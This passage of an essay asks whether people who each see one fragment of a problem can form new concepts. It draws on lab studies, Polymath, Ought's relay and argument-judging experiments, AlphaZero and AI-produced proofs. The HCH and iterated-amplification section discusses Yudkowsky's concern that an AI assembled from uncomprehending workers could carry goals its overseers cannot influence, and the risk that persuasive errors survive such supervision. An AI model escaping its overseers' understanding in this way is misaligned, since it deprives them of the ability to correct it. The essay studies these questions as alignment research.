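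The other laboratory studied how the friction of flowing blood affects the cells that line an artery. From 1987 onwards, the group developed its concept of "arterial shear" through a series of devices, including a channel that sends liquid over cells on a slide and, later, a living model of the artery wall. Each device incorporated what the group had learned so far, and researchers who arrived later could start from there. Equipment can apparently serve as a shared memory, as a library of formulas did for Zhao and colleagues' model.

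### Reasoning out loud in molecular biology

Dunbar's recordings show smaller steps because he and his coders counted individual statements. In 16 meetings, four from each laboratory, the scientists used 99 analogies. Forty compared something with the same organism and 57 with a different organism. Only two were the kind of bold comparison from outside biology that fills popular histories of science, such as a monkey typing Shakespeare, and the scientists used both to explain a point rather than to form a hypothesis. More than half of the comparisons with other organisms (31 of 57) began with a computer search for a gene with a similar sequence, which requires no insight.

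Much of the groups' reasoning was about unexpected results. In four meetings of one laboratory, 18 results contradicted or exceeded the researchers' predictions and 22 matched them. The unexpected results prompted 176 exchanges in the group, while the expected ones prompted 23. Twelve of the 18 unexpected results led to new hypotheses. At a talk in a laboratory that studied HIV, the speaker drew 11 general conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or rejected seven of them. In that laboratory, 30 per cent of the inferences combined premises from different people, and 12 per cent involved more than two people.

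The meeting that the researcher later misremembered was about a disease in which immune cells attack the body. Dunbar changed the names of the diseases and kept the biology vague to protect the group. Everyone had assumed that one type of cell is drawn to the heart and another to the joints, and that each starts the disease when it arrives. The researcher had found both types in both places. The head of the laboratory asked what the two types had in common that let them into the heart. Somebody else's experiments suggested an answer, and other people built on it. After two rounds, the group proposed that one mechanism lets the cells in and a different one starts the disease, and they all shouted with excitement.

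Dunbar counts this as conceptual change and compares it to the separation of heat from temperature. He concludes that new concepts come from many small changes, as new species do. The comparison with heat and temperature seems too generous. The group already had separate ideas of entering an organ and causing a disease there, so they could always have said that the two have different causes, but had never had a reason to. The Florentine experimenters could not have stated the corresponding claim about heat. Dunbar says that the group also had to change other concepts of autoimmune disease, which might answer this objection, but the biology is disguised, so readers cannot judge whether it does. The meeting, as he reports it, is excellent evidence that several people can share the reasoning behind a new hypothesis, but only weak evidence that they can form a new concept together.

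### The Polymath projects

Polymath was an attempt to find out how far a research problem can be split into small contributions. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether many people could solve a problem together by posting comments. He hoped nobody would have to think very hard alone, and asked people to post small ideas before going away to develop them further.

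The problem concerned long strings of the digits 1, 2 and 3. A "line" is the set of three strings produced by replacing every x in a template with 1, then with 2, then with 3. For example, the template 1x3x gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. By a 1991 theorem, any collection that contains a fixed share of the strings, even 1 per cent, must contain a line if the strings are long enough. Gowers wanted a more elementary proof, and after about six weeks he announced that the group probably had one. He and Michael Nielsen later counted 27 contributors and about 800 mathematical comments, totalling some 170,000 words.

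Gowers had expected dozens of regular participants, but the number soon settled to a handful of mathematicians he already knew. He and Terence Tao were among the most active. The regulars read almost everything the others wrote, and newcomers found it hard to catch up. Although the comments were small, most came from people who were following the whole problem.

The discussion did produce useful definitions. One, the "equal-slices" measure, gives strings different weights. Normally each of the nine strings of length two has a probability of 1/9. Under the new measure, one first chooses the number of 1s, 2s and 3s, with all six possibilities equally likely, and then chooses the order. The string 11 now has a probability of 1/6, and 12 has 1/12. This measure suits the problem better because it makes a random line easier to relate to a random string. The definition is conservative, and it was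 valuable because it made a proof easier to find.

In 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath project brought this figure down to 4,680 within months. Then James Maynard, also working alone, found a different method that gave 600, and Tao independently had much the same idea. A second round of group work lowered the figure to 246. The group was very good at improving a number that everyone could see, while the changes of method came from individuals. This is only one episode, and a method is not quite a concept, but it fits what one would expect if only the person developing an unfinished idea can see its value.

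An earlier project, on a problem posed by Paul Erdős, ended without a solution. In 2015, after a reader of his blog suggested a connection with his other work, Tao solved the problem using a simplification that the group had published five years earlier. An intermediate result can therefore remain in a public notebook until someone is able to use it. However, Tao had taken part in the original project, so he was not an outsider using other people's work.

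### Origin, recognition and spread

Members of the nerve-cell laboratory supplied different pieces of the new understanding of bursts, which seems to have come from the group rather than from one person reworking their ideas over years. A defender of the restructuring view can reply that each member still had to stop thinking of bursts as noise, and that they managed it because they all watched the same simulation and talked about it for months. Dunbar's biologists and the main Polymath contributors had the same advantage. These groups are evidence that a concept need not form in a single mind, but not that people can form one when each sees only a fragment, because nobody in them worked that way. Experiments that give each contributor only a few minutes are a more direct test.

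Planck's case separates deriving a result from understanding it, which biographies usually treat together. If Kuhn or Darrigol is right, the calculation existed for more than five years before anybody clearly understood that it required discontinuous energy, so nobody had to hold the concept for the steps to be written down and checked. But physicists could reason with the concept only after Einstein and others had reworked their own ideas about energy. The long mental effort still took place, but after the derivation and in different people. Similarly, Nersessian says that scientific revolutions often consist of many connected episodes of problem-solving spread over generations.

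A concept is easier to spread in small steps than to discover that way. A student today can learn about Maxwell's extra term from three lines and natural selection from another three, and can check every line. Kepler took up to 13 years to replace "soul" with "force", but his readers could make the change as soon as he told them to. But most of these scientists never tried to share their work in pieces, so the fact that they found their concepts slowly and alone is poor evidence that others could not have shared the work.

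## Splitting reasoning among people who each see one part

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described HCH in 2016 as a way to define what a person would conclude about a question after thinking it through properly. Suppose Hugh has one day to answer a question and a machine that answers any smaller question exactly as he would, given a day and the same machine. The machine's answers come from imaginary copies of Hugh, who consult further copies, without end. Each copy sees only the question it receives.

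Nobody could build this, but a training method called iterated amplification approaches it one layer at a time. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a person answer questions with the help of several copies of a weak AI system. The system learns to imitate the team's answers, and the person then starts again with copies of the improved system. To compare two designs for a city's transit system, the person might ask one copy about costs, another about likely usage and a third about risks, and then weigh the answers. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the system can learn from it as long as several copies do slightly better together than one does alone.

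Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles. In one, each number from 1 to 64 points to a number on the same list, and the question is where someone ends up after following the pointers many times. With made-up numbers, a worker can split the question like this:

> From 5, six steps lead to 41.
> From 41, six steps lead to 17.
> So from 5, twelve steps lead to 17.

The worker gets the first two lines from other workers, who split their own questions in the same way, and nobody has to look at the whole list. The system needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples per puzzle to learn how to split the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But in these tests a program written in advance split the questions, not a person. Christiano and colleagues say that the results do not show whether people can break up interesting real tasks. The puzzles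 also did not require a new idea, since the program already contained the rule for halving the number of steps.

### Workers who live for one day

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, set Christiano a much harder task in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which also includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky imagines bright workers who each live for one day. They know only arithmetic in the morning and can understand algebra by the evening. He asks how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

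This is a method of training neural networks. A network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them to reduce the network's error. The gradient lists how fast the error rises as each weight increases. The Hessian is a table of how fast each entry in the gradient changes as each weight changes. It helps in deciding how far to move the weights, but a network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Hessian-free optimisation never writes the table out. It uses only the table's effect on a proposed change v, which one can estimate from two gradients:

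> Hessian × v ≈ (gradient at w + εv − gradient at w) ÷ ε

Here w stands for the current weights and ε for a small number. Suppose there are two weights, a and b, and the error is a² + ab + b². The gradient is then (2a + b, a + 2b). With w = (1, 1), v = (1, 2) and ε = 0.1:

> gradient at (1, 1) = (3, 3)
> gradient at (1.1, 1.2) = (3.4, 3.5)
> (0.4, 0.5) ÷ 0.1 = (4, 5)

A worker who learned algebra that afternoon could check these lines without knowing why anyone would want the answer. Yudkowsky chose the example because it has no helpful everyday comparison. Acceleration can help explain a second derivative to a beginner, but he doubts any metaphor would let someone who does not understand calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design.

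Yudkowsky allows that the workers could succeed in one way, by carrying out by hand, one instruction at a time, a program that is itself a capable AI system. The method might then appear in their output, but they would understand it no better than the clerk understands density. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. Yudkowsky is mainly worried about safety, because if the workers do not understand what they are computing, their good intentions cannot influence what the program does.

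Christiano agreed that these were real difficulties. For safety, he hoped to build the system without any step that introduces harmful goals, and he said he had never relied on the claim that well-meaning parts make a well-meaning whole. He accepted that the workers would do no better than one person who could think for as long as necessary, but he expected even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. He called the dispute "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks where he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

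Their readers argued about how long a worker needs. One thought that 100,000 scientists with a week each could probably match one scientist with a year, but that scientists with ten minutes each could not match one with a week. The reason is that newcomers have to catch up. Suppose every worker reads all the notes so far, and each minute of new work adds 12 seconds of reading for everyone who comes later. If the workers have ten minutes each, the first does ten minutes of new work, the second eight and the third 6.4. The total new work never reaches 50 minutes, however many people join. With a week each, the limit is five weeks.

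The chain can pass this limit if each worker reads only some of the notes, or if somebody shortens them. A new concept is a good way to shorten notes, as "stripes × length" was in the egg experiments. So workers who hope to find a new concept at the end may also need new concepts to keep going.

Another contributor to the same discussion answered that workers can divide up any theory that people can write down formally. On this view, intuition is only a faster way to reach what formal work would also reach. That is convincing for calculus as it exists today, with its notation and rules, but less so for people who have to invent the notation first. One reader predicted good demonstrations within a year or two. When someone asked about them two years later, the answer was that work on easier physics problems was making reasonable progress, but much more slowly than its supporters had hoped.

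### Checking Ramanujan's results and finding them

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, often without being able to explain how he reached them. Mathematicians have since proved almost all of them. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu accepts that explicit verbal reasoning can verify such results but doubts it could reproduce the intuitions behind them.

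Zhu gives the example of a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan immediately answered with a continued fraction that covers streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and had then asked himself which one.

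Yudkowsky's workers could check the solution by the evening. The two totals are equal if:

> x(x − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2
> So x² = n(n + 1)/2.
> So (2n + 1)² = 2 × (2x)² + 1.

The last line means that (2n + 1) ÷ 2x is very slightly more than the square root of 2. The continued fraction for that root produces a series of closer and closer approximations. It starts at 1/1 and turns each fraction a/b into (a + 2b)/(a + b), which gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12 and so on. Every second fraction corresponds to a street:

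| Fraction | Houses in the street (n) | House (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 17/12 | 8 | 6 |
| 99/70 | 49 | 35 |
| 577/408 | 288 | 204 |

A team that divided the 451 possible street lengths among its members would also find the street with 288 houses. But the members would have no reason to think of a continued fraction, and they would have to start again to find the next street, which has 1,681 houses.

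Today a student can learn this method as a routine, so an intuition can become a procedure that other people follow, though someone still had to write the procedure. One suggestion, in reply to Zhu's question, is that HCH could study an AI system that reasons like Ramanujan and work out why its guesses succeed, though this might take far more effort than the guessing did. Another possibility, raised in the exchange about Yudkowsky's challenge, is to replace insight with a huge search through possible ideas. That requires a reliable way to judge the ideas, because a large enough search will also turn up bad ones that happen to impress the judges.

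### Companies and ordinary thinking

John Wentworth, who also works on AI safety, thinks anyone who has worked in a company should already know that people are bad at splitting up intellectual problems. In what he calls a deliberately one-sided rant, he describes a business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law. Wentworth expects them to write a worse contract together than an owner who also knew the law would write alone. An engineer who agrees with him recalls that the members of a good ten-person team constantly had to explain things to one another, because the easiest way to solve a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm.

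Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on an assembly line. But he objects that a general method of supervision needs every part of a problem to divide, and a single part that doesn't could ruin the result. He also worries that if workers in a large tree pass up whatever seems most compelling, a persuasive mistake may get further than a true but less persuasive claim, even if everyone is honest.

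Companies are imperfect evidence because they must limit costs and their employees have rival interests. Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that copies of one person would have less reason for office politics and could practise a shared routine until it worked. Iterated amplification can also work despite waste that would bankrupt a company. These replies weaken the comparison with companies, but they don't answer the objection that a single part may be impossible to divide.

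Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, observes by contrast that a single mind already works by splitting problems. Someone multiplying 12 by 17 in their head may think of 10 × 17, then 2 × 17, then add 170 and 34. Each of these answers simply comes to mind. Harth thinks people choose a friend's Christmas present in a similar way, by asking what the friend enjoys or has complained about. If he is right, the restructuring view cannot depend on a contrast between breaking a problem up and thinking about it as a whole.

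Harth nevertheless doubts that HCH would be very capable, for two reasons. People revise their questions as they learn, and a worker with an hour can do this only a few times. Workers can also communicate only in words, so they cannot pass on a skill that takes many examples to learn, and they may leave out something that matters to the larger problem.

His rough model assumes that each answer improves understanding in proportion to what the thinker already understands:

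> understanding after t questions = (1 + c)^t

A worker whose understanding doubles with every answer (c = 1) but who has time for only ten questions ends up with 1,024 times the original understanding. A person who gains only a thousandth from each answer but asks 10,000 questions ends up with about 21,900 times. Nobody has measured c, and the comparison assumes that each worker starts from nothing. If a worker's notes could pass on most of what ten questions had taught, the next worker could continue from there. In the model, the outcome therefore depends mainly on how good the notes are, and experiments can test that.

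### A relay of programmers

Between September and November 2018, Ben Goldhaber and the research organisation Ought ran a relay for programmers. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming problem, then passed the code and a shared notes document to someone who had not seen the earlier work. A typical problem was to find how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for such a problem.

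The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. On one of the others, 13 attempts led to an answer that was off by only a hundred-millionth. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked on a problem about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9. Their program recorded the digits in each number, but one line recorded the first digit wrongly. The mistake was still there when the last player finished, after nearly seven hours of work in total. To find it, a player had to compare that line with the purpose of the whole program, and each player's ten minutes were barely enough to learn what the program did.

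One participant remembered ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. The turns that went best began with a clear next step that a player could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Players started to label their notes so others would know what to skip, and some spent their turns tidying up. When people work this way, deciding what the next person needs to know becomes a large part of the work.

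The organisers warned against using the results to compare relays with solo work. The players were new to relays and might have developed better habits with practice, and the experiment had no proper control group. The organisers said only that the relay was probably less efficient than solo work. The low number of solutions is also weaker evidence against relays than it seems, because many problems got less time than one person might have needed. Players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, and only 25 of the 40 problems had chains of more than five people.

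Every player also saw the original problem and could read the whole document, so only the time limit restricted how much of the work each person saw. The relay tested whether people can hand over unfinished work, which is only part of what HCH requires.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought later tried a stricter division, in which people judged single steps of an argument without seeing the rest. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported each of those with short quotations. A second expert chose quotations to rebut them. At least four other people then estimated how likely each step was to be sound, and an argument counted as true only if all its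 steps passed.

The main analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 the argument had smaller claims between the main claim and the quotations. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| Depth | Precision | Recall | All claims classified correctly |
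|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 55% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 65% |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 69% |

At depth 2, the method accepted 11 claims, ten of them true, for a precision of 0.91. It missed 14 other true claims. Ought chose the rules for combining the judgements after seeing the data, separately for each depth. For depth 2, a step passed if roughly its most sceptical judge gave it more than a 23 per cent chance of being sound. With a more ordinary rule, which ignored the lowest quarter of the judgements and required at least an even chance, precision fell to 0.60. That rule classified 59 per cent of claims correctly, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. So the judgements did help distinguish true claims from false ones, but precision would probably be lower than 0.91 on a new set of reviews.

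Their mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations referred to "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", which sound like teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults. A reader of the whole review could tell this from scattered details, including one character's college degree, but no short quotation could correct the impression. Similarly, a paragraph may make it clear that a critic admires a film even though no single sentence in it does.

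In other cases the judges missed a gap within a single step, even though they had all the context they needed to find it. One argument had two established premises, that a reviewer was glad a film had spread despite a ban in China and that the film made political statements. Its conclusion was that the reviewer was glad the political statements had spread, but the reviewer was actually pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. Ought suggests training judges better and using smaller steps.

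Smaller steps may help with gaps like that one, but not necessarily with evidence spread over a whole text. Somebody has to notice that five minor details together show the characters' ages, and then write a step that lists them. In this experiment, an expert who had read the entire review did that, so the judges were doing judgement checks on an argument that had already been divided up for them.

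### A wheel that improved along a chain

Yudkowsky was not sure that people of below-average intelligence who lived for only a day would ever invent the wheel. In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies how culture evolves, and his colleagues published an experiment in which students in France improved a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their results.

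| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Score on a test of understanding (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel travelled at about 154 metres per hour, so the chains achieved most of the possible improvement. In the test, students saw pairs of wheels and predicted which would reach the bottom first. To answer well, they had to know that a wheel speeds up more easily if its weights are near the centre, and that an off-centre weight can give it a better start. Later students scored no better than earlier ones.

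Another 14 chains could also pass on a written theory, but this made the wheels no faster. Of the 56 students who received a theory, only six got one that covered both effects. The rest got one that covered one effect or neither. Those who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better and the other one worse, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. A partly correct theory can thus keep its reader from finding the rest, much as a stored formula would in the egg experiments.

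The finding about understanding has not held up well. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, another team rebuilt the apparatus with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. They used two tests of 24 questions, removed the "no difference" answer, and added a control group that never used the wheel. In their chains, understanding rose along with speed. The original ten questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small gain. The later result does not show that better understanding caused the wheels to get faster, since people who see faster wheels may learn from them.

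A third group, in Gothenburg, questioned what the task measures. According to *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, students began with sensible ideas about where to put the weights, perhaps prompted by where they first saw them, and the chains then eliminated poor settings until a good one remained. This criticism is important here because the experimenters had fixed all 20,736 (12⁴) possible arrangements in advance. Nobody could add a spoke or think of a different kind of wheel. The chains are good evidence that people can improve a design by passing on results, even without an explanation, but the improvement required no ideas beyond those already built into the wheel.

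### What a test for a new concept would need

None of these experiments tested whether people who each see one part can form a new concept. The programmers already knew the mathematics and programming their problems required, or could have worked it out alone. The film judges evaluated claims in everyday language, and the students moved weights along spokes. We can learn from failures in such tasks that handing work over is difficult, and from successes that a group can solve a problem with concepts its members already have.

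A proper test needs a concept that the participants lack but that some people can find without help. Uniform convergence might work. An experimenter could recruit adults who are good at algebra but have never studied infinite series, and give them Cauchy's proof in simple language and a series that contradicts it, such as one whose running totals are x, x², x³ and so on. The participants would try to find a condition that makes the theorem true.

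The experimenter would compare three ways of organizing ten hours of work. In the first, one person works alone over several days. In the second, five people work together for two hours and see everything. In the third, 60 people work for ten minutes each, and each sees only a question from an earlier worker and the answers to any questions they ask. A variant of the third would let workers add to a shared list of definitions, to test whether the list can replace one person's memory. Each arrangement would need many repetitions, because most attempts would probably fail.

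The 60 workers would have to write all the smaller questions themselves, including which step in the proof to suspect. If someone who knew the answer divided up the problem, the division might supply the concept, as Smith's choice of dots and boxes did for her pupils.

A correct repair should not count as success on its own, since workers could just exclude every series that causes trouble, as Abel did. The experimenter should also give the finished notes to new people and ask them about a different problem, such as when the area under an infinite sum equals the sum of the areas under its terms. Some of them would get the notes with the new definition removed. If those with the definition did clearly better, the workers would have produced something others could use to reason about new problems. If the solo workers often managed this and the 60 workers never did, even with the shared list,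 that would be strong evidence for the restructuring view.

The experimenter could also give another group the definition at the start and ask them only to check the repaired proof in pieces. This group might well succeed where the others failed, which would separate the difficulty of checking a concept from the difficulty of finding it. Language models would be much cheaper to test than people, but any model trained on mathematics textbooks has already learned uniform convergence. Testing them would require a concept that is absent from their training data but that the experimenter could still recognise in the models' notes.

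## Concepts formed by AI systems

An AI system's skill with a concept is no evidence that the system formed it, since the concept may come from its training data. A better test is whether the system repeatedly uses a distinction that people lacked, across different problems. A chess program that finds an astonishing move may only have found a new answer, which players can explain afterwards in terms of pins, forks and weak pawns. The program has a new concept if it plays better by treating a class of positions alike, and that class has no reasonably short description in familiar chess terms.

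### What AlphaZero learned from its own games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing millions of games against itself, starting from only the rules. Its neural network takes a position as input and outputs suggested moves and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses the suggestions to explore continuations. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search ranked highest, and its estimates closer to the results of the games.

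*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) tested whether simple linear formulas could predict human chess concepts, such as king safety, from the internal numbers of AlphaZero's neural network. Many of these concepts were found in the network, although nobody had put them there. The study also tracked how the network changed during training.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that players did not already have. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. To find candidates, they compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search chose with a worse one it had considered. Here is a made-up version with three numbers per continuation instead of thousands:

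| | Chosen continuation | Rejected continuation |
|---|---|---|
| First position | (4, 2, 7) | (1, 5, 6) |
| Second position | (0, 3, 5) | (2, 1, 3) |

The chosen continuation has a higher first number only in the first position, and a higher second number only in the second position. Its third number is higher in both positions, so the simplest candidate is the direction that uses only the third number. The real method also searches for a weighting that scores chosen continuations above rejected ones while using as few of the numbers as possible.

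A direction like this may only reflect the particular positions compared, so Schut and colleagues tested whether they could teach it. They took a version of AlphaZero from partway through training that did not yet choose the right moves in positions where the candidate concept mattered. They trained it on some of these positions and kept the candidate if the trained version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. This is close to the first part of the test above, because what the examples teach has to carry over to new positions.

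To test whether candidate concepts were new, Schut and colleagues compared positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games, and kept the candidates that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's. For example, suppose each position is represented by three numbers, and human games vary only in the first two while AlphaZero's also vary in the third. A concept that lies along the third direction can then be reconstructed only from AlphaZero's games. However, this filter measures what people play, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters know it well but avoid it because one slip would lose the game.

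Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving candidates. They next studied more puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, then tried a new set. All four did better on the new set than on the first. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study small and preliminary, but think the improvement suggests that the concepts are at the frontier of human understanding. That is plausible, but studying AlphaZero's solutions also teaches a player what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. A comparison group that spent the same time studying AlphaZero's ordinary games would show how much of the improvement came from this familiarity.

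Other chess networks seem to move away from human concepts too. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65 per cent in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of a move. The deeper layers may contain new concepts, or they may just have discarded information the network no longer needs.

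AlphaZero formed its concepts by adjusting its weights over millions of games, not through a chain of reasoning. Each adjustment is arithmetic, so a person with enough time could check it against the rules. But a judgement check is impossible, because a single adjustment contains no claim about chess that a player could assess. In this respect AlphaZero fits the restructuring view, although its representations changed in tiny steps.

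### A proof built mostly from known parts

The proofs that AI systems produced in autumn 2026 are better evidence about chains of checked reasoning steps. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has 17.4 million lines, which would take a person 201 days to read at one line per second without a break.

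Long chains of rule-checked steps can evidently answer questions that defeated mathematicians for more than a century. Whether they contain new concepts depends on the definitions inside them, and finding that out takes human readers. The proof with the clearest human explanation so far concerns a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made about functions of many on-off switches. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

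> f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Each x is a switch set to 0 or 1. The influence of a switch is the change in f when the switch flips, squared and averaged over all settings. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.5² = 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 when x₂ is on and not at all when x₂ is off, so its influence is 0.2² ÷ 2 = 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if a function stays between 0 and 1 and each of its terms multiplies at most d switches together, at least one switch has an influence above a certain threshold. The threshold depends on d and on how much the function varies, but not on the number of switches.

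The probability that a quantum computer outputs "yes" is a function of this kind. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can estimate that probability for most inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running instances of an unreleased Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean verified it.

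*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof in four main steps, accepting weaker numerical limits to make the ideas clearer. A central idea is the fractional certificate. An ordinary certificate is a set of bits whose values determine the answer. For example, if the question is whether most of three bits are on, and all three are, any two of them form a certificate. A fractional certificate gives each bit a weight, so that any input with a different answer differs from the original in bits whose weights add up to at least 1. In the example, a weight of ½ per bit is enough, because at least two bits would have to change to change the answer. The weights total 1½, compared with 2 for the ordinary certificate.

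Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had applied fractional certificates to the same problem in 2023, so the AI system did not invent this concept. PSI credits their ideas as well as David Reimer's. The proof's main new element is an inequality that connects certificates with influence, together with the lemmas behind it. Blanc and colleagues discuss how each of their four steps relates to earlier work, and they told PSI that the proof brings everything together "in a rather magical way". The proof therefore seems to be mainly a new result built from existing concepts.

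Aaronson (2026) had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture when he announced the result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. He believed the proof because Lean had accepted it (a rule check) and because other experts had gone through it and understood it (judgement checks).

### A "price" for matrix multiplication

Multiplying two 2 × 2 tables of numbers, or matrices, in the obvious way takes 8 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use 7. Applying his method to blocks within blocks reduces the work for n × n matrices from about n³ to about n^2.81, because 8 is 2³ and 7 is about 2^2.81. OpenAI's models have now proved that the lowest possible exponent is 9/4, although many researchers had expected it to be 2.

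Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains how the two halves of this result came about. The half showing that 9/4 is achievable appeared in October. It uses Strassen's theory of tensors, which are arrays of numbers that can encode a multiplication problem. Soon afterwards, Rafael Pass found an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to more number systems and showed that this type of argument cannot get below 9/4. By 27 October, Shpilka (2026) had also given an explicit algorithm in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

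The half showing that no method can beat 9/4 followed on 24 November and contains more that looks new. The proof gives tensors a "price" that behaves like a distance between the locations of their shared indices. Matrix multiplication has three shared indices, which form a triangle. The critical arrangement is a tripod with three equal arms, and this yields the ratio 9/4. Most of the 111 pages use this picture, along with objects called "sphere tensors", to show that a faster algorithm would allow certain networks to be compressed repeatedly until their price fell below a lower bound established in companion papers, which is a contradiction.

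The price is a serious candidate for a new concept because it turns a question about counting operations into one about distances. It would be a useful concept if it also helped with other problems, as uniform convergence did. The October half spread quickly among specialists, but it came out seven weeks earlier, so it is too early to conclude that the price is harder to learn.

Readers can understand what OpenAI proved without understanding the price. The short statement that Lean checks describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, and gives the rate at which their smallest possible number of operations grows. The new notions appear only in the proof, as conservative definitions, so they cannot change what the theorem means. The manuscript also covers programs that divide, which the Lean version leaves out. Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division does not change the exponent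 over infinite number systems.

Papers that no machine has checked are less secure. In October, OpenAI withdrew three such papers in algebraic geometry after someone found a sign error. But machine checking can take a lot of work on steps that people judge quickly. *Complexity and Lean* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, gives the example of a known proof that needs n^k ÷ 2ⁿ to be less than 1 for inputs of length n. If k is 3, this is false at length 9 (729 ÷ 512) and true at length 10 (1,000 ÷ 1,024), so short inputs need separate treatment, which people usually skip. The proof also assumes that a computer can quickly combine a few strings of bits, which is obvious to any specialist but very complicated to prove in Lean.

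### A code that an expert did not recognise

An even stronger candidate for a new concept comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the hundreds of results the company released on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is hard to find an answer even slightly better than the one a standard method gives.

Proofs in this area often use a code, a redundant way of writing a message that lets a checker test it by reading only a few places. In the "long code", one goes through every set of possible messages and records whether the actual message belongs to it. If the possible messages are red, green and blue, there are eight sets, and "green" becomes:

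| Nothing | R | G | B | R, G | R, B | G, B | R, G, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A noise test changes a set slightly and compares the entries for the original and changed sets. If there are many possible messages and somebody has followed the code, the entries usually agree, because a small change rarely adds or removes the actual message.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, looked at OpenAI's proof on the day of its release. Her husband, Aaronson (2026), quotes her messages in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code", which is built recursively and differs from both the long code and the known "short code". She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had to ask OpenAI's model Astra to piece together basic claims about the noise test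 that were scattered throughout the paper.

If a specialist doesn't recognise a construction in her own field, it is probably new to people. But this was a first impression, and Moshkovitz suspects that a more natural code might also work. If so, the strange code could turn out to be a detour that nobody uses again. Lean's acceptance of the proof doesn't rule this out, because a proof checker also accepts valid proofs that take detours.

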